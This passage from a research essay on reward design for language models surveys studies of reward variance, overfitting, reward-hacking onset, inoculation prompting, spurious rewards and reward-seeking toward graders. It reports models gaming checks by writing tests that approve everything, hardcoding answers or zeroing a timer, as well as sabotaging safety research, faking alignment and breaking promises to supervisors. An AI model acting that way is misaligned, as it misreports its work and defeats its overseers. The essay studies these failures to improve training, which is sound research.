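The bound is only a minimum, so it doesn't imply that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) does prove, for a basic policy gradient algorithm, that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. But this improvement is in the training reward, which may not be the true reward.

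### An accurate reward that barely trains

A perfectly accurate reward can make training arbitrarily slow, because it can rank every response correctly while giving them all almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove this for any starting policy of the simplified kind. They also construct a reward that trains quickly even though its accuracy is at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible responses. It scores one very good response far above the others and ranks the rest backwards. Training with it takes time at most proportional to one over the starting probability of that good response.

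The four answers from the first section show both effects. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −10, and their initial probabilities under the model are 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001. We compare three rewards, all scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | True reward, rescaled | Flat reward | Scrambled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.998 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
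| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.142 |
| Initial speed of true improvement | 1 | 0.007 | 3.5 |
| Mean true reward, best of 13 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The speeds come from the gradient formula above and are relative to training on the true reward. At the start, the scrambled reward raises the true return about 500 times as fast as the flat one. It also raises it faster than the true reward does, because most of the true reward's range separates the very rare answer D from the rest, leaving little difference between the three answers the model usually gives.

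With best-of-n sampling, the ranking changes. The flat reward does as well as the true one, and the scrambled reward does slightly worse than both. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n, because it selects the best of the responses drawn. So which reward is better depends on whether the designer plans to train the model or only sample from it.

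Multiplying a flat reward by a large constant would speed up learning in our example, which uses exact gradients. Doubling all rewards quadruples their variance, and multiplying the flat reward by 1,000 would make learning faster than with the scrambled reward. But real training estimates the gradient from samples, and multiplying the rewards also multiplies the noise in these estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

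The better of two rewards can also depend on the starting policy. Suppose that two responses to a prompt are equally good, and that each of two rewards gives 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. If the model produces a response with probability p, the reward that favors it has a variance of 4p(1 − p). That is 0.64 when p is 0.2, but only 0.000004 when p is one in a million. A model that often gives the first response and almost never the second will improve quickly with the reward that favors the first and hardly at all with the reward that favors the second. The reverse is true for a model that often gives the second and almost never the first. Razin and colleagues' proof compares starting policies with the same expected true reward, so the difference doesn't come from one policy being better than the other.

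### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these results on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold function and trained five proxies on its preferences, varying how many training prompts had pairs of responses from Pythia itself rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained Pythia three times on each, with six passes through the prompts each time.

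| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate but raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with a reward's variance, −0.283 with its accuracy on Pythia's own responses, and −0.507 with its accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.940, as one would expect if training needs a signal that is both strong and correct.

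These correlations rest on only six rewards, and the negative ones depend heavily on the squeezed reward. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends on which rewards one compares. The gold reward gives better evidence because nobody deliberately flattened it. Training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did for the first couple of passes.

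Longer training can reverse this advantage. The gold reward levelled off sooner with a proxy, and it can eventually fall because of reward hacking. Models trained on accurate rewards also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. A designer might therefore prefer a proxy for a short training run and the true reward for a longer one.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models on four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on a standard accuracy benchmark but had the highest variance for every starting model. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. The reward model that gave the most gold reward differed between starting models, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all of them.

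### Rewards that fit only one learner

If the best reward depends on the learner, a reward tuned on one learner may fail on others. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. A reward is overfit to some learners if it beats another reward on them but loses to that reward across a wider range of learners. The problem could be common, since 22 of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

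They tested this in an environment that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true reward counts the steps on which it isn't hungry. Eating keeps hunger away for only one step, and a thirsty agent can't eat. At each step, an agent that isn't thirsty has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Singh and colleagues originally tried 3,240 rewards with Q-learning, and every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about right, since an agent that gained too much from drinking didn't eat often enough.

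Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards under different discount factors and learning rates. They also used 107 expert-written rewards to train agents with four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks) and A2C (a policy gradient method). They ranked the rewards by the average true reward that ten agents accumulated during training, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated.

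| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A reward's rank under one learner barely predicted its rank under another. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so learning may not explain all the disagreement in the first three rows. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't affect which policy is optimal, yet the correlations are just as low. Some of the disagreement may still be noise, because rewards that work about equally well will rank in a different order each time.

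The largest differences persisted in repeated tests but were smaller than they first appeared. With one reward, DDQN reached a total of 232,055 and A2C only 107, out of a possible million. Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward because the difference was so extreme. The intervals they report from 30 repeats of the test imply averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. In a similar case, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 raised the average over 1,000 new runs from about 13,000 to 94,000.

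Random variation is a general difficulty for anyone who judges a reward by the policy it produces. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, splits the variance in a trained policy's performance into two parts:

variance between rewards + average variance between training runs on the same reward.

Most of the variation in results appeared to come from differences between rewards in simple grid tasks, but from differences between runs in continuous robotics simulations, where a single run therefore provides little evidence about the reward.

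Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the hungry and thirsty agent. All the available algorithms could learn from the true reward, but 97 percent of the participants added other rewards to it. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. The researchers retrained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward that each of these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, or 68 percent, an abandoned reward did much better than the final choice on at least one algorithm. One participant gave up a reward that earned 138,092 with DDQN for one that earned 1,031.

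This test is looser than the definition of overfitting because it doesn't check whether the final reward was better on the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly rather than overfit.

Fifty-three percent of the participants also submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the rewards over time. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. This reward would fail the best-policy test no matter which learner was used.

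A reward tuned to one learner may still work in new environments if the learner stays the same. Sorg and colleagues built two grids in which an agent's model of the world was wrong in one spot, because of a dark room in one grid and a strong fan in the other. For each grid they searched for a reward that could penalize actions whose results the model predicts badly. In the dark-room grid, the agent earned 0.0896 worms per step with the reward tuned for the fan, the same as with the reward tuned there, and 0.0138 with the designer's own reward. In the fan grid, it earned 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.0806 with the one tuned there and 0.0335 with the designer's own. The tuned rewards made up for a weakness that the agent had in both grids.

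A defender of the definition could answer the charge of overfitting by averaging over many learners, as Booth and colleagues do in their own definition of an optimal reward. But then someone has to decide which learners to include and how much weight to give each.

### Good teachers and aligned rewards

Razin and colleagues call a reward a good teacher if training on it raises the true return quickly. This seems a poor practical definition of "aligned", even though designers want a reward for the behaviour it produces. Under that definition, the true reward itself would be misaligned for the forager, which ate one worm in 10,000 steps. It seems better to say that the reward described what the designer wanted, but the agent could not learn from it.

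The scrambled reward shows the opposite combination. It ranks the disastrous answer D above A and B, but it is an excellent teacher for a model that gives C a fifth of the time, only because that model rarely gives D. If we swap the starting probabilities of C and D, training on the scrambled reward lowers the true return from the first step, because the high-scoring answer that the model often gives is now D. By contrast, small enough exact gradient steps on the true reward never lower the true return from any starting point.

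DeepMind (2020), in a post on how agents exploit flawed task descriptions, divides the work of building an aligned agent into reward design, which should capture the intended outcome, and algorithm design, which should produce agents that achieve high reward. On this view, tailoring a reward to a learner's habits is partly algorithm design. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The optimal reward problem already makes this separation, because F represents what the designer wants and r is whatever reward helps the agent achieve it. But the optimal reward problem takes F as given, so it can't replace the earlier standards for judging F.

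The separation also helps when something goes wrong, because poor teaching is usually easier to notice than misalignment. The proxy return hardly rises under a flat reward, so the designer can see that training has stalled. A misaligned reward is harder to spot because the proxy return may rise as the designer hoped while the true return falls.

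## One reward, different training recipes

How soon a misaligned reward does damage depends on the rest of the training recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the training problems, the algorithm and its settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured this with 325 training runs under 33 recipes. They trained language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems, and gave every answer a reward of

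0.5 · (1 if the code compiles) + 3 · (1 if it passes the real tests or a weaker check).

The weaker check can be exploited in both versions of the environment. In one, it runs a test function that the model can write itself, so the model can pass by writing one that approves everything. In the other, it runs only the examples in the problem statement, so the model can store their answers in its code. A successful hack earns a reward of 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Hacking therefore ties for the highest reward, and the reward fails Hubinger's best-policy standard under every recipe.

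### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem or the learning rate shifted the onset. The initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict the onset, which sometimes came sooner in a model that had rarely hacked at first. The onset also varied by chance. The median onset of five runs differed by 24 percent, on average, from that of five other runs with the same recipe.

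Sampling more answers per problem can make hacking start earlier because it makes a rare hack easier to find. Suppose the model hacks once in a thousand answers. A training step with 16 problems and 16 answers to each has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one hack. With 64 answers to each, the chance is 64 percent.

The order of the problems matters because of how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores answers. It samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose one of 16 answers is a hack and all of them compile. If none of the others is correct, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of the others are correct, it is only 0.9 above. So training reinforces a hack much more strongly on a problem that the model can't solve. This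 may be why hacking took over earlier when the easy problems came first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

They also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve or hack each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes with the larger model, with an average error of 11.3 percent. They also used it to pick four promising problem orders, which they tested in real runs. Hacking set in 96.6 percent later, on average, than with four standard orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it did.

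But a later onset doesn't mean the model would never have found the loophole. If hacking hadn't taken over by the end of a run, Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset. For the recipe with a lower learning rate, the simulated and real medians matched exactly, probably because hacking never took over within the available steps, though it might have with more training. A designer who stops in time can still get a useful model from this reward, like the user of the four-answer proxy who draws only 13 answers.

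Even the random seed can decide whether a model exploits a faulty reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a language model judged answers to math problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

The harm a given reward error does also depends on the starting model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers reversed the rewards for some of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test with 40 percent of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word or phrase. The damage depended on the extra reward for using the phrase and how often the starting model already used it. A designer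 can partly work out the extra reward from the checker, but has to sample from the model to learn how often it uses the phrase.

### The prompt used in training

Two models can hack equally often in training and behave very differently elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming environments with loopholes. The models learned to hack, and then also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. When training on a narrow bad behaviour produces broad misbehaviour like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The team also tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a system prompt during training that presented hacking as acceptable. Those models still hacked, but they did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

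Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. One of their inoculation prompts stated that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

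The same code earned the same reward in both cases, but the model earned it in different situations. The prompt is part of the state, so the inoculated model received reward only in states where hacking was allowed. A policy that hacks everywhere and a policy that hacks only with permission differ only in states that training never reaches, so no reward can separate them, as in Abel and colleagues' example. How the model generalizes determines which policy it learns.

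*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows this split in two Qwen models. They exploited a loophole almost 100 percent of the time when the prompt contained an added instruction from training, and almost never when the researchers removed that instruction.

The effect doesn't require a reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed answers, to train GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

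Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The simplified policy from the previous section, which has one logit per response, illustrates this. Imitation raises the logit of the training answer at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. For a Spanish answer that the model would give 1 percent of the time, the rate is 0.99. An instruction that makes the answer 90 percent likely lowers the rate to 0.1.

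Two other results fit this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training. Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the behaviour gave no protection.

### Results that qualify inoculation

Inoculation may leave the bad behaviour in place but make it depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models learned to write insecure code under a prompt describing them as malicious and evil. They still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues had also found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour in inoculated models. A designer who tests only with the usual prompt could miss this misbehaviour.

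The benefit also doesn't appear in every setup. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment with openly available models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model six times on the same reward, changing only a sentence about hacking in the prompt. Some prompts forbade hacking, some allowed or requested it, and others were neutral or left the sentence out. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked for it. Inoculation gave no clear protection, and inoculated models had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests. With one run per prompt, though, some of these differences may be due to chance.

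Golechha and colleagues also compared two runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty. The models hacked at similar rates, but the one with the stronger penalty more often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then hacked anyway. If this holds more generally, a stronger penalty could make hacking harder to notice without reducing it.

Jose and Stastny tried to give a model permission to hack before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix loopholes. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The documents had already raised misbehaviour on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but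 the difference remained without that test.

They suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the model's association between hacking and misbehaviour, strengthened it instead. In another experiment, they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. The same reinforcement learning had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen the documents. What a model learns from a reward can therefore depend on what it has read about the behaviour that earns it.

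Some models learn to hack without developing the broad misbehaviour that inoculation is meant to prevent. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied programming environments with loopholes, without telling them about the hacks or training them on documents about hacking. Both models learned to hack often, and GPT-OSS often wrote that it would cheat before doing so. But misalignment stayed near zero on the six tests from the Anthropic experiment, except on one test, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

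Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause the problem deliberately. Partway through training, they added a prompt stating that hacking was forbidden and a sign of a misaligned model. Hacking fell briefly, then recovered because it still earned reward, but the models showed no broader misbehaviour.

They don't know why their results differ from Anthropic's. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples made both of their models broadly misaligned, so the models aren't immune. Documents about hacking can't be essential either, because the Anthropic researchers also found broad misalignment when they described the hacks only in the prompt. Perhaps a model that faces many different hacks learns a set of separate tricks, while a model that repeats a few learns to see itself as a cheater. The environments and rewards also differed between the studies, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. A commenter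 adds that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning failed and were never published. If so, the published results make it look more common than it is.

### Rewards without information

Even a reward that contains no information about the task can improve a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with several others. One assigned each answer 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5 for every policy, so the reward is trivial in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

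The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model started at 49.4 percent.

| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

With Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong-label rewards usually brought no improvement, and some models got worse.

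Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards partly to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. Without clipping, random rewards would raise and lower each word's probability equally on average. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 10 percent can rise to 12 percent or fall to 8 percent before clipping stops it. A word with a probability of 90 percent can fall to 72 percent, but its upper limit would be 108 percent, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases for high-probability words but no increases, so the words the model was already most likely to produce tend to become more likely.

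One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is to reason by writing Python code, which helps even though the model can't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they didn't. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

This habit can't explain the whole gain by itself. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, using code 90 percent of the time would give

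0.9 · 60.9 + 0.1 · 28.0 = 57.6 percent,

a gain of about 8 points. Even using code every time would add only 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards. The model must also have become more accurate within at least one of the two kinds of answer.

Memorization may explain part of the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. The MATH-500 problems had evidently been in Qwen's training data, so a reward that reinforced its existing behavior could have helped it recall the answers.

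Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base model did much better without the official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement just brought it up to the score it could already get without that format. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

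They conclude that contamination of the test was the main cause of the gains. The arithmetic experiment supports this, but it doesn't fully rule out the other explanation, because writing code without running it may not help much with long calculations. Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, also support this conclusion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

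Contamination probably can't explain every effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data were not contaminated, and that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's choices are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using two checkpoints that trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. One still changed more than the other, so the difference came from their starting weights.

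On either explanation, training with the random reward brought out habits or memories that Qwen already had and didn't teach it mathematics. The same reward did little for models without those habits or memories. Judged by Qwen's score alone, the random reward would look nearly as good as rewarding correct answers.

### What the model comes to want

These experiments bear on Alex Turner's 2022 argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. In policy gradient training, the reward is only a number that sets the size and sign of each update to the network's weights. It strengthens whatever computation produced a successful answer, and that computation may not involve any idea of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin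 at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

Turner defended this view again in 2025, after reward hacking had become common in language models. Most of the hacking involves unintended solutions to a task, such as storing the expected answers in the code. Turner distinguishes this from choosing actions because they raise the reward signal. But Turner withdrew one of the original arguments, that a network would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. Language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts. If a model thinks about its reward early on and then does well, training can strengthen that way of thinking.

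Some readers doubted that the distinction is very reassuring. One replied that recent models do seem to want to solve the task, in a weak sense, but that what they count as solving it, which can include tampering with test code, is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program faster and instead changed the timer to always show zero. It is hard to say whether that model found an unintended solution or attacked the measurement of its reward.

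Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the process that scores its answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on such beliefs. Simply telling the model what the grader prefers could make it suspect a test, so they changed its beliefs with synthetic documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature f and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They reversed the preferences for a second copy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as

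grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the user has a negative gap.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

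| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. It also tended to grow across a set of programming tests, while the gaps between parties other than the grader changed little. After reading either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets drew its attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

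They also measured models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, starting from GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, the same two models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. The average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS, and far less for Kimi. A model can thus become much more sensitive to its grader even when its training doesn't produce the broad misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw.

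These results support part of Turner's argument but make it less reassuring. Reinforcement learning doesn't by definition turn a model into a reward-seeker, since the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader. More training in the same run, however, made the model more reward-seeking without anyone asking for that. The measurement also can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal.

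Even a reward that passed every test in the earlier sections might not determine which model training produces. Suppose the reward favours exactly what the developers intend in every training situation. One model does what the developers intend, and another does what it predicts the grader will reward. If the second model's predictions are correct, both models give the same answers in training, so they earn the same return under any reward. The training recipe may then decide which one the developers get.

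Under Hubinger's scheme, this would be an inner alignment problem, so it doesn't show that the reward itself is misaligned. But the usual remedy for an unwanted goal, adding new training situations, may not work. Moving the coin can correct the agent that runs to the right, because the reward then favours a different action from the one the agent has learned. In new situations, however, the reward-seeking model can also work out what the grader rewards, and it will earn full reward again.
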